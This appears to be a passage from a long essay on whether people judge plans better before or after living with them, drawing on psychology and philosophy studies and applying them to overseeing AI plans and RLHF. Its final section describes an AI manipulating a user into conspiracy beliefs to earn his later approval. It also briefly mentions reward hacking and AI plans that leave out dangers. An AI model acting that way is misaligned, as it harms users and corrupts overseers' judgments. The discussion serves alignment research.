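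People seem to predict the broad pattern of their feelings correctly. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* concludes that they predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. Dore et al. found that people could also predict which of sadness, anger and fear they would feel most strongly.

The clearest failures occurred when options differed in something that people overlooked. Most students in the poster study preferred the less satisfying terms because they did not see that a final choice would help them. If students in the housing lottery had been free to choose, they could have made a similar mistake by picking a well-located building over one with better company. Ranking is therefore probably reliable when the options differ greatly and in obvious ways. It is harder with a shortlist, where the obviously bad options are already gone.

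### Dialysis and treatment wishes

Mistaken forecasts matter most when people use them to decide about medical treatment. Patients whose kidneys fail will die without a transplant or regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, usually for several hours three times a week. A healthy person might well think life on dialysis would be unbearable.

In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, a handheld computer prompted each participant many times a day to rate their current mood. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were in worse moods. But when the healthy participants imagined being on dialysis, they predicted much worse moods than the patients reported. They also underestimated how good their own moods were, so part of the gap came from pessimism about moods in general.

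Rating moods as they occur avoids the memory errors that affect most health surveys, but the objection of Levine and colleagues still applies, because the healthy participants had dialysis in mind when they answered and the patients often did not. The comparison also left out patients who had died or given up dialysis. And patients can be in a good mood and still badly want to be off dialysis, as many on transplant waiting lists do. The study is good evidence that healthy people overestimate the misery of daily life on dialysis, but it does not show whether an adapted patient's view should override a healthy person's.

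Many people write down their treatment wishes in advance, in case they become too ill to express them. This works best if the wishes stay the same. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies that measured how often people gave the same answer about end-of-life treatment on two occasions. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Seriously ill people changed their answers less often than healthy older people did, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it.

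Seventy percent stability may be little better than chance. Suppose 80% of people refuse a treatment in each of two surveys, but their first and second answers are unrelated. By chance, 64% would refuse twice and 4% would accept twice, so 68% would appear to have stable wishes. Stability figures therefore mean little without knowing how many people gave each answer.

Nine of the studies looked at changes in health, and the review found no consistent relationship between these and changes in people's wishes about treatment. This is some evidence against the idea that everyone who becomes ill discovers that they can cope and starts to want more treatment. However, the answers mostly concerned imagined situations, so the studies could not compare a wish written in good health with the same person's judgment after living with the treatment.

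People also forget that they have changed their minds. In a 2008 study by Stefanie Sharman and colleagues, older adults chose treatments for imagined illnesses and then chose again a year later. About three quarters of those whose choices had changed wrongly remembered making the new choice the first time. Someone who makes this mistake may leave an outdated living will in place because they believe it still matches their wishes. Stockholm's residents similarly misremembered their earlier views of the congestion charge.

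### Asking someone who has been through it

People can predict their feelings about an event more accurately by asking somebody who has experienced it than by imagining it. In 2009 Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Wilson tested this with speed dates. Before a five-minute date with a man, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some women first saw his photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman from the same university had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw another woman's rating made errors about half as large.

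The speed-dating experiment had only 25 participants, but a second one with 88 produced the same pattern. In that experiment, students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how somebody else had reacted than when they knew about the event itself. In both experiments, people wrongly believed that information about the event would be more useful, so they would probably not have chosen the better method on their own.

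The method depends on people reacting alike. Suppose that individual reactions to the same event, rated on a 100-point scale, have a standard deviation of *s*. Using one other person's rating as a forecast then gives a typical error of √2 × *s*, because that person and the forecaster each differ from the average. If the forecaster typically misses by 22 points when imagining the event, the other person's rating is more accurate only when *s* is below about 15.6. Averaging ten people's ratings raises that limit, but only to about 21.

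Tomlinson and colleagues' findings show one way that relying on someone else's rating of an experience can mislead. A person who worries about being abandoned should not expect a new relationship to make them as happy as it made a less anxious friend. Asking someone with similar worries would help them predict better, but they may not know that this similarity matters.

The timing of the other person's answer also matters. Somebody who has been on dialysis for five years can describe life after adjustment but may have forgotten how hard the first months were. A patient deciding about dialysis would ideally hear from people at several stages, including some who stopped treatment, though they are harder to find than people who continued.

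For plans that affect a whole city, the equivalent is to find out how residents elsewhere judged a similar plan after living with it. A city considering a congestion charge can ask people in Stockholm, and also in Gothenburg, where opposition softened with experience but the charge did not win majority support. When a plan is new, nobody can be asked. A simulated outcome is only another forecast, and the people who see it have still not lived with the results.

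## Experiments on judging options from descriptions

When nobody has lived with a plan, the overseer has to judge it from a description. Experimenters can change the description while keeping the options the same, which lets them measure how much the description affects the judgment. Surveys on road charges can't measure this.

### Labelling one option as current

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one decision, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Each student saw only one version of the question. Some saw four possible splits, with no mention of the current one. Others read that the commission already used one of the four and could keep or change it.

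| Split between cars and roads | Chose it when it was current | Chose it when no split was current | Chose it when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

Some of these percentages come from only about 20 students, so the pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six questions and fitted a simple formula. If a share *n* of people choose an option when nothing is labelled as current, about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is current, and about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is current itself. Labelling an option as current, instead of labelling another one, therefore raises its share by about 17 percentage points, however popular it is. If two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, about 59% choose the current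 one and 41% choose the other.

A policy gains this label when it comes into force. According to the formula, a charge that 40% of people would favour with no label on either side should have 33% support before it starts and 50% afterwards, which matches the two Gothenburg surveys. The 40% was chosen here to produce the 33%, however, so only the 17-point rise is a real prediction. Support rose by about 30 points in Stockholm and by 48 points among French smokers asked about bars, so the label cannot fully explain those increases. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also applied their formula to elections, but warned readers to treat that example as a metaphor.

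Another question measured the effect in money. Students imagined running a firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one. When the firm was in the older building, they valued the better location at about 10% of the newer building's rent. When it was in the newer building, they wanted a rent reduction of about 22% before they would leave. Like the driver who counts losses double, they valued the better location about twice as much once they had it.

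In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. The effect appeared again for the safety budget, an investment and a choice between jobs. It was weak or absent for the colour of a new car, although students in the original experiments had shown it there too. Xiao and colleagues point out that a buyer can change the colour by telling the dealer and knows exactly what the result will be. Somebody deciding whether to leave a job may think of moving house and losing friends, even if the question mentions neither. Part of what looks like bias in these experiments may therefore be sensible caution about drawbacks that the experimenter left out.

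Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have often chosen the current arrangement themselves and lived with it for years. Some evidence for this comes from a study of car insurance described by Xiao and colleagues. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had a full right to sue after an accident by default, 75% kept it rather than give it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for that right, only 20% bought it. Choosing insurance is a single decision between two known contracts, but a long plan gives the bias more chances to affect decisions. If an overseer approves a ten-year plan in yearly stages, each stage will have become the current state by the time the next one needs approval.

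One of the original experiments resembled a plan in stages. Students running an imaginary airline leased aircraft for one year and then for the next, and could change the fleet between years at no cost. When the first year's forecast was good, 18 of 28 students leased a large fleet, and 14 of those 18 kept it for the second year although the forecast had turned bad. Of all 28, 57% had a large fleet in the bad year, compared with 43% of students whose bad year came first. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

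### The reversal test

An overseer who suspects status quo bias in their own judgment can check for it with a method from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which applies to any quantity that somebody could raise or lower. If raising the quantity seems bad, the overseer considers lowering it. If that also seems bad, the overseer has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels of most things are worse than some nearby level, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were not.

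The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised the test to defend genetic enhancement of human intelligence, but it also works for more ordinary decisions. Suppose an AI that manages a reservoir proposes keeping it 85% full instead of 80%. The overseer refuses because a fuller reservoir makes floods more likely, but also thinks 75% would be worse than 80% because the town might run short of water in a drought. The overseer then needs a reason to think 80% is the best level. If engineers calculated it from a century of rainfall records, that is a good reason. If the reservoir has simply always been 80% full, status quo bias probably contributed to the refusal.

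The present level can also be worth keeping when it isn't the best. Changing it may take more work or money than the improvement is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept that this could be true of moving the United States to the metric system. The reservoir company might have to rebuild its pumps to gain a slightly larger reserve. Risk can also justify a refusal if a mistake could flood the town while success would bring only a modest gain. But uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse, because the results may turn out better than expected as well as worse, so the overseer still has to compare the expected harm with the expected benefit.

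Judgments about costs and risks can be biased too, so Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. Suppose a leak threatens to lower the reservoir to 75%, and the overseer approves smaller releases to hold it at 80%. Years later, workers repair the leak, and the level will rise to 85% unless someone increases the releases. An overseer who would let it rise has accepted the level they refused before, along with its flood risk. If they would instead order larger releases to keep the level at 80%, their objection passes the test.

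Bostrom and Ord argue that the second decision already accounts for transition costs and risks, but this is only partly convincing. If changing the releases is expensive, an overseer could sensibly leave the level at 80% today and at 85% after the repair, since both choices avoid that expense. The overseer may also let the water rise because people tend to prefer doing nothing, which would replace one bias with another.

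The test suits small changes to one quantity, such as a budget or a water level. Bostrom and Ord note that it gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. A plan to build a laboratory and decide the next steps from its experiments has no obvious opposite. An overseer could still test parts of it, for example by asking whether a smaller laboratory would be better if a larger one seems too dangerous. The test also applies only to refusals, so it can't identify plans that an overseer approves too easily.

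### Reading about a rare event and encountering one

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after getting it. Their doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen such a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) suggests that this difference is one reason doctors and patients disagree about vaccination.

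The researchers tested the idea on 100 students in Haifa, using six choices between pairs of simple gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

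One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32 points, with no loss otherwise. The average losses are almost equal:

- certain loss: 3
- gamble: 0.10 × 32 = 3.2

Of the students who read this description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked. The readers acted as if the 10% chance were larger than it was, and the clickers as if it were smaller. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

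Much of the difference arises because small samples often miss a rare loss. Students typically clicked each button about seven times, and the chance of drawing no loss in seven clicks is 0.9⁷, or 48%. To a student who has seen only zeros, the gamble seems to lose nothing. Of the 25 students who sampled this pair, 12 encountered the loss less often than its true probability implied, and all 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also seemed to matter more, since the second half of a student's clicks predicted the final choice better than the first half.

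Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that such bad luck in sampling explained almost everything. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. It predicted only 27% of the clickers' choices when Fox and Hadar applied it to the true probabilities, but 69% when they applied it to the frequencies each student had actually seen. That was slightly more than the 63% it predicted for students who had read the descriptions. On this view, people judge options the same way whether they read or click, but those who click have usually seen too few outcomes.

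*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) supports most of this argument with much more data, combining more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, far below the 36 points in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other. In about a third of the choices from experience, people had not seen every possible outcome.

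To test whether sampling error was the only cause, Wulff and colleagues picked out cases in which the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities. They had enough of these cases to examine six gambling problems, and a gap remained in five. They concluded that small samples are the largest cause but not the only one.

Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, offer a reason why some gap might remain. A description tells people which outcomes are possible and which are certain, but someone who has clicked a button 20 times and lost 3 points each time still cannot rule out a larger loss on the 21st click. Matching the frequencies does not remove this difference, which could also explain why the gap is largest when one option is a sure thing.

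### A plan with a small chance of disaster

Suppose every plan of a certain kind has a 2% chance of ending in disaster. An overseer who reads this figure will probably give it too much weight and refuse some plans whose benefits justify the risk. If the overseer approves such a plan, it will end without disaster 98% of the time, and the people who live with the results will then have little reason to worry about a danger they never saw.

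Experience can then make the overseer careless. If disasters are independent of one another, an overseer who approves 20 such plans has a 67% chance of seeing none (0.98²⁰). They would need to approve 149 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Their acceptance of the outcomes they have seen is therefore almost no evidence that the plans are safe. An overseer could be too cautious at the start and too relaxed a year later, even though the plans were equally dangerous throughout.

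These experiments predict excessive caution only when the description includes the danger. If an AI's plan leaves out a way it could go badly wrong, the reader approves it because, like a student who never drew the loss of 32, they don't know about the danger. For a new kind of plan, any stated probability is also only someone's estimate.

Several differences make the size of the effect hard to predict for real plans. The stakes were small, with a loss of 32 points costing a student 64 cents. The students could also sample a gamble without suffering its results, whereas a city learns about a plan's dangers by being exposed to them. The gap was small when both options were risky, and refusing a plan usually carries risks too. But an overseer who thinks of refusal as safe faces something like the choice between the certain loss and the gamble, where the gap was about 20 points. Listing the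 risks of refusing next to those of approving might reduce the distortion, though the experiments did not test this on plans.

### Comparing options that people live with one at a time

A person has two job offers, one interesting and one tedious but better paid. While comparing them, she can see how much more the tedious job pays. Once she has taken it, she will be bored every day and will rarely think about the salary she turned down. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that people often choose badly because they predict their feelings while comparing options side by side (joint evaluation) but then experience only the one they chose, which is closer to separate evaluation.

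In one experiment, people imagined trying to sell a book they had written. Some rated how happy they would be with each of several sales figures, while others rated only one. Those who saw all the figures expected to be much happier with 160 copies sold than with 80, and happier still with 240. These differences were much smaller among those who saw one figure each. Comparison did not exaggerate the difference between selling no copies and selling some. Without a comparison, people may not know whether 80 copies is a good result, but they can tell that zero is a bad one.

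Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated this experiment in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and found the same pattern. They also repeated a second experiment, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. The book experiment measured only imagined feelings, since nobody in either group sold a book.

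In another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments, some students made a real choice between recalling a failure while eating a large chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small one. Most chose the failure and the large chocolate. But among students who were given only one of the tasks, those who recalled a success and ate the small chocolate were happier. The difference in size was obvious to students comparing the two chocolates but hardly mattered to those who had only one.

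Comparison can also improve a judgment. In an experiment that Hsee published in 1996, people priced two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the one with the perfect cover offered more. Without a comparison, they had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, which is surely the more useful book.

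Whether an overseer should compare plans therefore depends on what the plans are for. If a new park is meant to please residents, a difference they would notice only by comparing two designs may not be worth much money. But if one plan would lead to 80 deaths and another to 160, the difference matters enormously, even if people who read about only one plan would be about equally horrified by either. Long plans usually involve both kinds of difference, unlike small consumer choices.

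RLHF annotators usually compare answers side by side (joint evaluation), whereas users generally receive a single answer and act on it. The Bradley–Terry formula can make this mismatch worse, because it converts the share of annotators who prefer an answer into a difference in score. If 95% of annotators prefer a twelve-step plan to a ten-step one because it looks more thorough, the formula puts it 2.9 points ahead. In another pair, one plan depends on a permit that the user may not get. If few annotators notice and only 60% pick the other plan, that plan leads by only 0.4 points. The reward model then gives two extra steps about seven times as much weight as the permit.

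This example is inferred from the formula and from experiments on consumers, and the percentages are invented. A developer could test it by having one group of annotators compare pairs of plans and another rate each plan alone. If a preference disappears in the separate ratings, users may never notice the difference between the plans, but it could still affect them, as with the dictionaries.

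## Whether the later judgment deserves more trust

Someone who has lived with a plan's results knows things that nobody could have read in its description, which is a good reason to prefer their later judgment to their earlier one. But knowing how a plan turned out can also distort a judgment, and some plans change the people who judge them.

Judging a plan's results is also different from judging whether it was right to approve the plan. Someone who bets their savings on one spin of a roulette wheel and wins can be delighted with the result and still admit that the bet was foolish. Someone who endorses an outcome afterward is judging the results. An overseer also needs to judge the approval, because past decisions are a guide to which plans to approve next. Outcome bias and hindsight bias both affect that judgment.

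### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result when the decider could not have known that result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision to operate twice, once when the operation succeeded and once when it failed, with other cases in between.

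In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Average rating of the decision to operate | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician decided, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient decided, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician decided, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient decided, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

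A success raised the rating by 0.70 points across all the matched cases in the original experiment, and by about 1.1 points in the replication. The effect may be larger in the replication because participants could not repeat an earlier answer, as many students in the original experiment said they had done. Even after a failure, participants in the replication rated the decision above zero on average, so they thought less of it but did not condemn it.

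Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not affect the rating, yet their ratings showed the bias. Most people in the replication thought outcomes should count, so the effect partly reflected their principles. The 44 who disagreed still gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Neither study included people who did not learn the outcome, so it is unclear whether success makes a decision look better than it was or failure makes it look worse.

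Baron and Hershey also tested simple gambles, in which nobody could suspect the decider of knowing more than the judge. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

Outside experiments, the results of refused plans usually stay unknown, so overseers look worse for approving a plan that fails but usually not for refusing one that would have succeeded. If they expect others to judge them this way, they have a reason to refuse too many plans.

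Results can still be legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know how good the reasoning behind it was. Suppose half of an adviser's plans come from careful work and fail 5% of the time, and the other half come from careless work and fail 20% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the work was careless rises from 50% to 80%:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80

After a success it falls only to 46%. The students in the bypass case had nothing of this kind to learn, because they already knew the risk. Baron and Hershey add that results deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them about what they knew. An overseer who cannot check an AI's reasoning may be in the same position as those judges, and would be wrong to ignore results just to avoid outcome bias.

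### Remembering the past as predictable

Outcome bias can appear even when the judge knows the exact risk. Hindsight bias changes the judge's estimate of the risk, because people who know a result overstate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Students who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won. They put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who were not told the ending.

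Across 24 comparisons like these, naming an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 points. Some increase may be sensible, since a British victory is weak evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average.

In a follow-up that Fischhoff describes, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, much as Stockholm's residents forgot that they had changed their minds. Fischhoff worries that people who find few surprises in the past see little reason to change the beliefs that misled them. An overseer who approved a bad plan might conclude that the warning signs were obvious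 and that a little more attention would have been enough, when the plan's description contained none.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiment and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has aims so similar to those of the Seda study that it may come from the same participants.

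People may also be better at setting the result aside than Fischhoff's students were. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. An overseer can correct for the bias more reliably by writing down a probability before approving the plan and looking it up afterwards.

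### Defending what one has

People sometimes endorse a result they did not choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly switched the faces and asked participants for their reasons. Many did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected, an effect called choice blindness.

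Hall and colleagues (2010) did the same with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. Participants tasted or smelled two products, chose one, and then sampled it again after the researchers had swapped the contents. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People's mistakes about what they chose can affect what they want afterwards. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) had people choose between the same faces again, and found that believing they had chosen a face made them like it more. If this also happens with plans, someone who approved one plan and received another could sincerely endorse the plan they received, and even prefer it the next time.

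But choice blindness is also a reason to doubt the earlier judgment. A person who defends grapefruit jam a minute after choosing cinnamon-apple probably had no firm preference to begin with. The experiments are weaker evidence about choices people have thought about for a long time. For example, a driver who campaigned against a road charge will notice if the city introduces it.

People know what a law does once it is in force, but they may also start to see it more favourably as soon as it takes effect. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested this in three field studies, on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in certain places in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case people already knew the change was coming. Laurin compared attitudes shortly before and after the change, and found that they improved once it took effect.

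The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes Laurin's explanation that once a policy takes effect, we start "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better about it". The San Franciscans could hardly have discovered so soon that life without plastic bottles was better than they had feared. The effect varies in strength. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage had less effect on opinion.

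Pollsters could estimate how much of a rise in support comes from this immediate rationalization by looking at when the rise happens. Suppose support for a road charge is 35% the week before it starts, 40% the week after and 52% a year later. The first 5 points came before drivers had learned much about the charge. The other 12 might come from experience or from slower rationalization.

Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* that it can be useful to invent beliefs and desires that would justify an action already taken, because habits, instincts and social customs often contain information that conscious reasoning lacks. A person who keeps a custom and then looks for reasons to value it may find good ones. The argument applies less well to a smoker in Ontario, whose own habits had nothing to do with the ban.

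### Sour grapes

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He illustrated them with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was arguing against the idea that a society is just if it satisfies people's wants. If people want little because they have never been able to get more, satisfying their wants doesn't show that they are well off. Similarly, residents who approve of a plan they cannot undo may have stopped wanting the alternatives because they can no longer have them.

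Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer the city may have discovered its advantages or may just have adapted. If they move back and soon prefer the country again, their preferences are following their circumstances, but if they still prefer the city, they probably learned something. Stockholm's referendum was only a weak test of this, because the few weeks without the charge may have been too short for preferences to adapt back.

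An adaptive preference can also be good. The dialysis patients were in much better moods than healthy people expected, and they were not wrong about their moods. The fox's mistake is his false belief about the grapes. If he had taken up eating blackberries and enjoyed them, it would be odd to tell him that his enjoyment didn't count.

### Being glad without having been right

Sour grapes casts doubt on the later preference itself. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that a later preference can be entirely reasonable and still be no reason to have made the choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines an argument that people use all the time:

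1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it.
2. That preference will be reasonable and will not depend on misleading evidence.
3. I should prefer now what I will reasonably prefer later, provided I will be judging from at least as good a position as now.
4. So I should do it.

Harman rejects step 3, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Her clearest counterexample is a 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl does, she will love the child and be glad that she did not wait, even if she sees that her life would have gone much better otherwise. This is reasonable, because she will love a particular person who would not have existed if she had waited. But before she conceives, there is no such person for her to love, so the reason that will justify her later preference is not available when she decides, and she ought to wait.

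If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman argues that she can still choose wrongly, because waiting is much better for her. She also shouldn't make the choice that would leave her most intensely glad. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make life worse for all of them. Mary would be mildly glad if she prudently stopped at four, but once she had a fifth child, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable.

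A more disputed example is parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would allow the child to hear. If they decline, they will probably come to love a deaf adult whose deafness has helped shape his friendships and character, and they won't wish he had become someone else. Harman believes they should still choose the implant because deafness closes off important possibilities. Many deaf people disagree. Her case against step 3 needs only the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness does not oblige them to decline the implant.

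Beliefs may work differently from preferences. If a person knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, they will believe a bridge is safe, they arguably should believe it today, because the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. But what a person can reasonably prefer can change as they come to love someone or become someone different, even if they learn nothing new.

Harman does not reject the everyday argument altogether. She is right to stay in and work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she will be glad she did, since in that case she will be glad because working was the better choice. Later gladness is normally evidence for a choice, but she lists several things that can defeat it:

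- the gladness would be unreasonable
- it would come from misleading evidence
- it would come from love for or attachment to someone
- it would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been

This suggests that later approval of a public plan is better evidence in some cases than in others. Suppose a city knocks down an old district and builds a new one. Twenty years later, the new residents have friends, marriages and children that they owe to the district, and they would hate to undo the rebuilding. Residents of the old district might have felt the same way about it if it had survived, so the new residents' approval is poor evidence that rebuilding was the better plan. Few people owe their closest relationships to a congestion charge, so this objection applies less to later approval of one.

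### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot properly judge some choices beforehand. She considers people deciding whether to have a first child. She starts from the usual view that a rational person compares how good each outcome would be for them. People cannot make this comparison for parenthood because they cannot know what being a parent would be like for them until they have a child. Having a child may also change what they care about most, so even if they could predict every feeling, they wouldn't know whether to evaluate the outcome by their present values or their future ones.

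Paul suggests that people could instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This gives them a basis for deciding, but it doesn't tell them whether they will be better off. It is an even weaker basis for a plan that affects others, since an overseer's curiosity about what a city's residents would become hardly justifies approving a plan for them.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that parenthood is so hard to imagine. Even if it were, she argues, people could rely on what parents say about its value, much as someone who has never tasted a fruit can learn from others that it is delicious. She then considers an objection that draws on her own earlier argument. Parents may recommend having children because they are glad theirs exist, without realising they could reasonably be glad even if having them had been a mistake.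 Someone seeking advice should therefore ask parents what their days are like, not just whether they regret having children.

### Whose judgment should count

Suppose a woman opposed a plan, the government carried it out anyway, and she now likes it. A defender of her earlier judgment can point out that she formed it before the plan could influence her. If later approval could justify anything done to her against her will, anyone who could change her mind afterwards would be justified in doing whatever they liked to her. Harman gives the example of a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and be very happy with them. Nobody should take it just because they would be glad afterwards.

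The main objection to relying on the earlier judgment is that the person made it without knowing what the plan would bring. Outside influences had also shaped their earlier preferences. A driver who has never paid to enter the city has adapted to free roads, just as a driver in Stockholm has adapted to the congestion charge, and it isn't obvious why the earlier adaptation should count for more.

One reason to trust her later judgment is that she has seen the results and has to live with them. It would also be strange to ignore her future wants just because she doesn't have them yet. A young person who cares nothing about being 70 still has a reason to save for a pension. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions. But the plan may have produced the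 approval that now seems to justify it. And if the government had dropped the plan, she might have been equally glad of that, so asking her only after she has lived with the plan doesn't show how she would have judged the alternative.

Some philosophers therefore favour the judgment she would have made beforehand if she had fully understood the consequences. This would correct her mistaken forecasts without including any later rationalization. Christiano's proposal that an AI should do what its operator would approve of "upon reflection" relies on a similar judgment, as does the definition of reward hacking by what a designer would want if they understood it.

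Somebody has to estimate this judgment, and they may rely on their own opinions where they lack information. If Paul is right, some of the necessary knowledge also comes only with the change that the method tries to exclude. For example, people can't find out what it is like to love their child until they have one.

Which judgment to trust depends on why they differ. If the woman mispredicted the traffic, her later view usually deserves more trust because it is better informed. If only her reference point moved, her later view is no better than the earlier one, as with the driver who would defend a charge that costs her more than it saves. If she has become attached to what the plan created, her approval may be a good reason to keep it but a poor reason to carry out the same plan elsewhere.

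### When an AI can change the person who judges it

The choice between earlier and later judgments matters more when a system trained to earn approval can also influence the people who give it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores actions by one fixed rule, but their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a different rule for each cognitive state the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

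Sometimes a person would judge the same course of action best in every cognitive state they could reach. If there is no such course of action, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which evaluations count.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown them at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 to him and the AI acts five times.

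| Preferences used for scoring | Total if the AI always shows them | Total if it does nothing | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob's state at the start scores every action | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Current: Bob's state at each step scores that step | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |
| Final: Bob's state at the end scores every action | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 | Show them |

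Scoring by current preferences encourages the AI to manipulate Bob, accepting a loss at the first step to make him easier to please afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems work roughly like this when developers train them to maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Scoring by final preferences encourages manipulation even more, because Bob, once converted, also approves of his conversion. This method counts any later acceptance as a success, however the AI brought it about.

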